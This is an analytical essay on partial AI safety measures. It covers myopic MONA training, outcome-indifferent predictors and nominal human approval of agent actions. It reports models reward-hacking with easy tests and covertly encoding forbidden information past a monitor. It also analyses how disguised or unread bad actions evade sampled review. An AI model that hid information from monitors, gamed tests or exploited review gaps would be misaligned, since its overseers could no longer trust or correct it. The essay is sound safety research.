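The leak matters more in reinforcement learning, where a system's actions change what happens next. The main worry there is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering a user to get a good rating. Others take several steps, none of which would be enough by itself to get the high reward.

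In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to prevent the second type. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is the one that David Lindner, one of its developers, discussed on AXRP.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action *aᵢ* that maximises its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

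**rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]**

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent learns to maximise only this:

**rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ**

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but the overseer supplies the foresight. For example, an agent organising a conference gets approval for booking a hall early because the overseer can see why that helps. If the agent instead alters the form on which the overseer will later record scores, that step gets no credit for the higher scores that follow.

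Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. They prove that a MONA agent has control incentives over the present state, reward and approval but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has them over all present and future states and rewards. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to deceive the overseer about the present action. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue a hack because of a "character" it acquired in some other part of its training.

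### Three tests of MONA

The team built three environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was likely to produce multi-step hacks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each.

In the programming environment, the model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

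In the loan environment, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewrite to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to pass the nationality along in a form the monitor missed, and it scored higher than any honest method could. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

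One run suggests that the monitor was not the reason the ordinary model learned to hide information. In that run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still passed on the information covertly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

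The remaining environment was a gridworld, a simple simulation on a board of squares. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. The agent could get a second reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. A fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended.

The team also tested degrees of myopia in the gridworld by varying the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when the agent learns to choose an action. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the team made the overseer's approval less accurate, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, and doing it well required a longer horizon. Even with very inaccurate approval, the team found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking. This is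 the study's most direct evidence that partial myopia can be useful, though it comes from a toy problem.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The method works only if approval does not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model completed the task and the result served as the approval for the first step. The agent under training could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy instead. Multi-step hacking returned even though the optimisation was still myopic.

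This result bears on an older dispute about whether myopic training offers any safety at all. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, as a critic who warned that a myopically trained model might learn to optimise for itself. Another objection is mathematical. Let *M(s, a)* be the overseer's approval of action *a* in situation *s*. For any such approval, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

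**R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)**

Here *s′* is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in it. The agent's reward is the approval it gets now minus the best approval it could get next. Over a long series of steps these amounts cancel, so an agent that maximises total reward also chooses whichever action has the most approval. If an overseer's approval accurately reflects long-term consequences, a myopically trained agent needs to think about those consequences as much as an ordinary one does.

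The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with its training. If an agent could do something today that raised all of tomorrow's scores, ordinary training would credit today's action for the higher scores, and myopic training would not. The equivalence also does not account for human error. People might reward a delivery robot for each parcel it delivers and forget to penalise theft, so that it earns more reward by stealing a van. A person who judged the theft itself would be unlikely to approve of it.

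The dispute therefore depends on whether overseers can recognise useful steps before they see the results. They often can for an email or a short program, but for an unfamiliar research strategy they may have to wait for the results, and developers will then be tempted to base approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be to one who watches the whole task and rewards each step accordingly. They accept that the last option is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

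### The limits of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, for example, a model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. They think such hacks are often easier to detect if developers keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. Each step must also be too small to cause unacceptable harm by itself, which they say could be a severe restriction for a very capable system.

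Performance may also fall, a form of safety tax. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

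The experiments are also narrow. The team that invented the method designed all three environments to bring out the problem it solves. The language-model tests used one fairly small model and only two steps, so the evidence on longer tasks comes entirely from the gridworld. The gridworld code is public, so others can check that part of the work.

### What a partly myopic system still blocks

Leaky myopia fails in a predictable pattern, because a short optimisation horizon removes the incentive for plans whose reward comes after it but does little about plans whose reward comes sooner. Suppose a form of tampering lowers an agent's reward by 0.01 on each of ten steps and brings an extra reward of 1 on the tenth. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent gains 0.9, so training reinforces the tampering. With a horizon of five, the agent only loses 0.05, so training discourages it. The five-step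 agent has no incentive to begin this plan, even though it is not wholly myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in practice, the cut-off does not fully exclude later rewards. If training lets an agent look five steps ahead, its later actions within those five steps will reflect rewards beyond them. The researchers expect the result to be safer than optimisation over the whole task, but find it hard to predict.

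Leaky myopia is therefore most effective as a barrier against slow plans that take many steps, such as behaving well for months to win access or gradually corrupting the process that assigns rewards. The deception that worried Karnofsky is a plan of this kind. Leaky myopia offers almost no protection against a harmful program that a model writes in a single answer, or against an overseer's willingness to approve something that only looks good.

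A pretrained language model also keeps part of myopia's protection. It may compute information useful for later tokens, and in some cases plan a rhyme, but its training gave it no incentive to change the world to make later predictions easier. But a short training horizon does not remove any long-term aims the model picked up from human writing, and further training on the outcomes of long tasks would create that incentive.

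## Weak outcome indifference: predictors with a slight stake in results

A short horizon removes the reward for slow plans, but a single answer can still affect the world quickly. A forecast published in the morning can start a bank run by the afternoon. An outcome-indifferent predictor has no reason to slant such a forecast, since it doesn't prefer one result to another.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat the opposite property, which they call goal-directedness, as a matter of degree. They work at LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. They define a goal-directed system as one that favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. For example, a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no preference if its training treats all mistakes alike, but it has one if its designers count mistakes about cats double.

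### How indifference can be weak

A system may have a preference about outcomes that is very weak compared with the pressure on it to be accurate. Such a preference is often harmless.

A system may also be indifferent to some outcomes but not others. Many chatbots get further training on human ratings, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. Such a chatbot has a stake in pleasing its raters and may flatter them, but the ratings give it no direct stake in who wins an election.

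A predictor may be indifferent to outcomes only in familiar situations. It might give fair forecasts about weather and sport, which engineers test, but slanted ones about whether people should switch it off, which engineers seldom ask. Bengio and colleagues accept that their accuracy claims are about typical questions, and that after any finite amount of training a predictor may be overconfident about some rare ones. This is a problem for a safety barrier because the rare questions may be the dangerous ones.

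### Two forecasts that would both come true

A small preference does little when only one forecast is accurate. Suppose the chance of rain is 5% whatever anyone announces, and a forecaster slightly prefers an empty park, which a forecast of rain would help bring about. Training uses the same log loss as pretraining, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what actually happens. Announcing 6% instead of 5% raises the expected loss by about 0.001, and announcing 99% raises it by about 4.2. If an empty park is worth 0.001 to the forecaster on the same scale, the preference can shift the forecast by only about one percentage point.

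Suppose that the forecast affects the event. If the published forecast of a bank's failure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct, so a predictor whose only goal is to give the true probability has no reason to choose one over the other, and even a very slight preference can decide which it gives. The preference that moved the rain forecast by one point could move this one by 94 points and cause the bank to fail.

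Training can create such a preference without anyone intending it. If the predictor's score depends on what happens after publication, its expected log loss is:

**Forecast of 5%: −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.199**

**Forecast of 99%: −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056**

Announcing the failure incurs the lower penalty, because a bank's fate is easier to predict during a panic. Selecting predictors by how accurate their forecasts prove once published would therefore favour those that announce failures, even though nobody gave them a goal about banks. A preference for keeping the bank open would have to be worth more than about 0.14 to outweigh this advantage. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a similar temptation for a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup, who could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

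In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues distinguish a prediction that is the best one for the world it brings about from a prediction that has the lowest loss when every prediction is scored on the world it would bring about. In the bank example, 5% and 99% both meet the first condition, but only 99% meets the second.

A predictor that learns only from a fixed record of past banks gets no such signal, just as a language model gets none from pretraining on a fixed text. This removes the pressure to announce a failure, but it doesn't determine which of the two forecasts the predictor will give for a new bank.

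Engineers can also bring the pressure back by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes experiments with learners that got credit only for the present step. When an outer procedure repeatedly copied the best performers, it could produce learners that gave up reward now to make later steps easier. Something similar could happen with the bank forecasts. Suppose engineers save two versions of a predictor that are equally accurate about the past, and try each on a different set of banks. The version that announces failures will have the lower loss, so the engineers will keep it, even though no training step rewarded steering.

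### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the incentive to make forecasts come true. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only those hidden answers are scored. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when nobody sees a forecast, an answer of 99% has an expected log loss of about 4.4, against 0.2 for an answer of 5%. The oracle can't improve its score by causing a panic, because nobody sees the answers that are scored. The drawback is that the oracle predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer, which may differ greatly from what happens when somebody does.

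Fornasiere and colleagues borrow from this work but still account for the forecast's effects. During training, they would ask the predictor only conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 20%. The correct answer is 5% for any published figure below one half and 99% for any figure above it. The predictor then reports what each forecast would lead to and does not choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these conditional answers accurate is still an open problem.

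A person or program still has to choose which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the least certain forecast. For the bank, this rule would select 5%, because 5% is closer to an even chance than 99% is, but it would avoid the panic only by luck. If the bank failed 1% of the time without a panic and 60% of the time with one, the same rule would select 60%, and publishing that forecast would start the panic.

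Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the predictor, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. It may, for example, prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. The system as a whole is then no longer indifferent to outcomes, but engineers have written down its preference and can inspect it.

Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once published. Suppose a bank fails 80% of the time if the forecast chance of failure is below 50%, because nobody prepares, and 10% of the time if it is above 50%, because the government steps in. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the forecast that comes closest to being correct. A forecast just below 50% would miss by 30 points, while one just above 50% would miss by 40. The scaffold would therefore publish the lower forecast, and the bank would usually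 fail, although the higher one would usually save it. Even a rule that considers only accuracy can have large consequences, which is a good reason to keep the rule visible.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

The Scientist AI predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Its training aims at what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting assumption, or prior, with the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues want this predictor to be outcome-indifferent, but they can't inspect a network and read off its preferences. Instead they impose consequence-invariance on the training process, so that nothing in it depends on the effects of using the predictor's answers. This rules out several practices that would otherwise seem sensible:

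- Engineers may not choose between checkpoints, the saved versions of a predictor, by measuring their errors after deployment. They may use only measures that come from the fixed dataset.
- They may not reward the predictor for results in the world, even for preventing harm.
- They may not rank predictors by the results that they expect from them.
- They may not feed the observed effects of a predictor's answers back into the same training run.
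- If training simulates the effects of publishing a forecast, it may not use those effects to adjust the forecast that caused them.

The design bans rewarding the predictor for preventing harm because such rewards could teach it to distort its forecasts for people's own good. Nobody could then trust its estimates of harm. The scaffold handles all harm prevention instead.

As an exception to the rule about feedback, engineers may record the observed effects as ordinary data for a later training run, but they may not use those effects to choose which future predictors to keep. This will be hard for a company to obey, since companies normally drop products that did badly in use. As in the dispute over Google Maps, engineers could follow every rule within a training run while the company still selected predictors for their results.

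Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. A training process is consequence-invariant if swapping possible futures, without changing the past or the prior probabilities, makes no difference to how it updates a predictor. In their example, a point on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that always published 75% would be accurate and would still move the point 50 steps to the right, on average, in 100 steps.

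A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it must treat left and right as interchangeable. If it pulls the point towards a target on the right, it must pull equally towards the target's mirror image on the left, so it can't steer the point to either from everywhere on the line. It could still steer the point towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The mathematical property therefore guarantees indifference only among outcomes that can be swapped in this way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such swaps the predictor's language can express, which they have not analysed.

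The design also doesn't require the predictor itself to be invariant throughout training, because any lopsided error would break the symmetry. The ideal end point of training is fully indifferent, but no real predictor will reach it exactly. Even in this design, an actual predictor is only weakly indifferent, and the safety argument is about how likely that weakness is to be dangerous.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

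Bengio and colleagues' safety argument considers only harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too great. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor could cause a disaster only if it repeatedly underestimated such risks.

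They next argue that predictors with this pattern of errors are rare, even among predictors that are equally accurate overall. Finally, they argue that consequence-invariant training has no signal that would lead it to the rare dangerous ones. The theorem combines these claims:

**chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell**

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With a threshold of 0.69, a predictor could double the odds of harm, raising a 1% chance to about 2%, without counting as dangerous.

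*R*_shell describes predictors before training, when their settings are random. If we sort all possible random predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies any band's share of dangerous predictors.

At any moment in training, the predictor is in some band. Within each band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The only hard part of the proof is showing that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

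Invented numbers show how a leak uses up the safety margin. Suppose that *R*_shell is one in a billion.

| *C*_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 billion or more | No limit |

Suppose *C*_bad is 100 without any leak, and engineers break the rules once by choosing among 100 checkpoints according to their results after deployment. The chosen checkpoint can be dangerous only if at least one of the 100 is, so the limit on that chance rises at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, which is a real loss but leaves most of the margin. If they repeat the selection four times, each time among 100 new variants of the last checkpoint chosen, the chance could rise by a factor of up to 100 million. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the predictor is safe, though it might still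 be.

When outcomes influence a predictor's training, the damage depends on how strongly they shape the model. An occasional lapse weakens the safeguard a little, but outcome-based reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model thousands of times according to results, could eliminate almost any safety margin.

### How rare dangerous predictors might be

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

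Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The caution is necessary because common-cause failure can make this calculation wrong, just as it can for barriers in a chemical plant. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 misunderstands how isolation affects people and therefore misjudges all 10,000 messages. The dangerous share is then at least one in 1,000, whatever the calculation for independent errors gives. The number of separate mistakes that a disaster requires therefore matters much more than the number of messages. Bengio and colleagues similarly acknowledge in their appendix that their estimate can collapse if the dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

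Engineers also cannot simply measure *R*_shell. Almost no randomly drawn predictor would be as accurate as a trained one, so testing random draws would reveal little about the dangerous share among accurate predictors, which matters most. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none would not prove it. The researchers also suggest that methods from statistical physics might help estimate the share.

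*C*_bad raises Demski's worry that training might produce inner optimisers whose goals it never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, because the predictor must still show the same coordinated pattern, which is rare among predictors with the same loss.

This reply is persuasive about predictors that go wrong at random, but an inner optimiser would not be a random error. If searching for ways to reach goals happens to help a network predict, training will favour networks that search, and some of these may have harmful goals. The share of dangerous predictors would then grow even though training never rewards harm. The paper allows for this kind of accidental link and proposes a test for it. Engineers could compare predictors with similar losses and check whether quantities that guide training,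 such as the gradients, also indicate which predictors are dangerous. If they do, *C*_bad may be large. The paper reports no such test, so the size of *C*_bad remains a matter of judgement.

Another objection is that a predictor might have information that its answers don't reveal, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design includes an "explainer", which proposes plain-language statements that would support or undermine a forecast. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training penalises it for inconsistent probabilities. A false cover story would therefore tend to make its forecasts less accurate. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

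### What the proof leaves out

The theorem is about a design for a system that nobody has completed. The plan depends on converting ordinary text into attributed claims, but Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm. They argue for their assumptions about language and training but have not measured them. Their accuracy results describe what happens with enough data and computing power, but do not establish how much is enough.

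The guardrail judges answers one at a time, but small risks can accumulate. If each of 300 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these effects added up, the total increase would be 3, and the odds of harm would be about 20 times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that even a perfectly honest predictor be safe over its whole period of use, and they say that developers must check or assume this for each application. If this assumption holds, the predictor's safety approaches that of the ideal as training brings it closer to the ideal. This result is simpler than the bound and requires no claim about *C*_bad, but the bound still matters because developers always stop training before the predictor reaches the ideal.

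The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact. It also defines safety relative to what the data support, so if the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, neither the ideal predictor nor its guardrail will recognise it.

LawZero's public statements are less careful than the paper. The title of its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states as fact what the paper argues is probable under assumptions. LawZero also writes that the training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem only limits the chance of a dangerous predictor, and that limit depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said, "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The paper supports the narrower claim that honesty would remove one source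 of danger.

### Honest answers that still do harm

Critics have mostly responded to the proposal that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, before the theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system can't learn what causes what by passively studying data, because a correlation may have several explanations and only an experiment can decide between them. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The predictor's data would also include the results of past experiments, and a reader can learn from a drug trial without conducting one. The objection is stronger where nobody has yet run the experiment, because an agent could run it but the predictor could only report its uncertainty.

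The post also warns that training on human writing would bring back a model that can play malicious characters. The design addresses this with attributed data, in which a threat is evidence about the person who made it, not an example to imitate. Hubinger and colleagues raised a harder version of the problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They considered asking a predictor for a future text, such as a research paper that would make AI safe. If dangerous AI systems will write many papers by then, an accurate predictor may produce one of theirs. The user would then receive a dangerous system's advice, even though the predictor has no preference about the result. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict the public to factual questions and forbid questions about what an agent would do, which should block the most direct requests of this kind.

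In the post's other main example, which involves no malicious character, somebody asks how to cure cancer, and the most accurate answer is a series of steps that includes building a powerful agent. Pure indifference gives the predictor no reason to push the user towards that agent or to withhold the answer. LawZero concedes that the predictor can judge whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. The guardrail might block the answer if its designers had listed building such agents as a harm. Otherwise, the only safeguard is the person who reads the answer and decides whether to act on it.

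## Nominal human mediation: what approval without scrutiny still does

A person who decides whether to act on an AI system's answers can reject a dangerous one even when every other safeguard has failed. But this protection does little if the person approves everything.

Human mediation is nominal when a person must approve an AI system's outputs but seldom examines them. Consider an accountant who must approve each payment that an AI system proposes. On a quiet day, she compares every invoice with the order and refuses those that don't match. On a busy day, she looks only at the amounts. At the end of the quarter, with 400 payments waiting, she selects them all and clicks "approve". No money moves without her consent in any of these cases, but in the last one her mediation is only nominal.

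### What makes approval meaningful

British law gives people extra protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as automatically refusing a loan. The law treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a company can't avoid the rules by having an employee click a button.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a reviewer should assess the decision while there is still time to change it, and should have the authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's limitations, and should consider the data behind the decision.

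Other governments have been vaguer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted only "solely" automated decisions, a rule an agency might escape by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stressed that officials may use their own discretion. The other seven called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it.

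A reviewer can have authority, training and time and still approve everything, so a better test is whether they would have rejected a bad output. If an accountant would have approved a forged invoice just as readily as a real one, her approval adds no judgment. A company can measure this by planting forged invoices and recording the share she approves, which is her probability of failure on demand.

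### Why people approve what they should refuse

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, like a driver who doesn't brake because the collision alarm is silent. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, like a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it usually works.

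Green cites research that found automation bias in experts too, and found that it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. For example, London police who used live facial recognition to look for suspects in public judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were.

Encouraging people to disagree with the system doesn't solve the problem, because they often reject the wrong recommendations. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. Explanations can also make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

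Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, and even a careful one will often be wrong. Noticing that a command would delete a company's database should be easier, so his conclusion might not apply to people who supervise AI agents.

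### When the system is better than its reviewer

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

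One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. It used equally accurate AI systems for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Participants could tell when the AI had misidentified a bird, but had little idea which hotel reviews it had misjudged.

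The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the pattern matches the earlier study, which drew on almost entirely different experiments.

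These studies measure average performance, whereas a safety barrier has to stop rare, serious errors. A reviewer who makes an AI system slightly less accurate overall could still prevent a mistake that would ruin a company, so the results don't show that removing the reviewer would be safer. They do suggest that reviewers will find it harder to know when to overrule a system as it outperforms them on more tasks.

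### What developers do when a coding agent asks permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before actions that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

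People who approve nearly every command may still be reading them. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't click "yes" to everything, though they may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures scrutiny more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

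Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' probability of failure on demand was therefore about 0.86, far above the 0.1 that the draft standard for chemical plants lists for an operator responding to an alarm.

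By the same counts, the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%, although they refused 13.6% overall. The two barriers therefore tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own company's systems might do better. But testers who cared as little as many tired employees do are a reasonable model of nominal approval, and even they stopped about one in seven dangerous commands.

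### Reading one action in twenty

Weak review can be much more effective against harms that take many steps than against harms that take only one. Suppose reviewers read 5% of an agent's actions closely and recognise 60% of the bad ones they read. They catch any particular bad action with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so they stop a single-action harm, such as deleting a company's backups, 3% of the time.

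Now suppose that the agent is stealing money in 100 small transfers, and the reviewers choose which actions to read at random. The chance that they catch at least one transfer is:

**1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

They have an even chance of catching one by the 23rd transfer. If they then investigate and halt the agent, they prevent most of the theft.

This calculation assumes that each transfer has an independent chance of being caught. If all the transfers use the same disguise, a reviewer who is fooled by one will probably be fooled by the others. The agent might also make all 100 transfers in a single session, while reviewers read one session in twenty in full. Or it might make them in a part of the system that nobody reads.

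| Where the bad actions fall | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| One bad action | 3% |
| 100, each sampled and judged independently | 95% |
| 100 with one disguise, which reviewers have a 60% chance of recognising | 60% |
| 100 in one session, when reviewers read 5% of sessions in full | 5% |
| 100 in places that nobody reads | 0% |

In all but the last row with 100 bad actions, reviewers read 5% of the agent's work on average and recognise at least 60% of the bad actions they should be able to recognise. Protection falls from 95% to almost nothing because of how the bad actions and the reading are distributed.

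Real reviewers seldom choose at random which decisions to scrutinize. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, includes a case study of a tool that marked job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. A good candidate wrongly marked red would therefore have had little chance of having the mistake caught.

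An AI agent could exploit such gaps without planning to. If bad actions succeed more often in places people don't read, outcome-based reinforcement learning will make the agent more likely to take them there. Reviewers can make this harder by randomly choosing what to read and not letting the agent know in advance.

Sampling also gives no protection to a person whose case nobody reads. For this reason the ICO doesn't accept occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement in decisions about individuals. Reading 5% of loan refusals could reveal that a system is biased, but it wouldn't help most of the people already refused.

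### What a click provides without judgment

An approval step can reduce harm even when the person doesn't know what they are approving. The most reliable benefit is delay. An agent that must wait for a click can't continue after everyone has gone home. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to use the check, but it suggests that asking permission noticeably slows the work. The delay prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem in the meantime.

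Approval can also leave a record of what the system proposed, who agreed and when. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how a person took part in each decision. Such records don't prevent errors until somebody reads them, but they help investigators trace an error and prevent it from happening again.

An approval step also gives people a way to stop the system. If a bank learns that its payment agent is faulty, its staff can start refusing payments at once, without having to build an off switch or find out where the agent is running. But someone has to learn of the fault and tell the staff who approve payments, and those staff must be willing to refuse.

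Requiring a named person's approval can make that person, or their employer, legally responsible for the result. The prospect of a lawsuit may persuade a company to give reviewers more time or better tools. Responsibility can also fall on a junior employee who had no control over how the system worked, as Green warns.

Users can give up even these benefits when approval becomes a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests. Switching off the requests removes the moment in which even a developer who clicks "yes" without reading could stop the agent, so the developer may learn what it did only afterwards.

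### Too much to read

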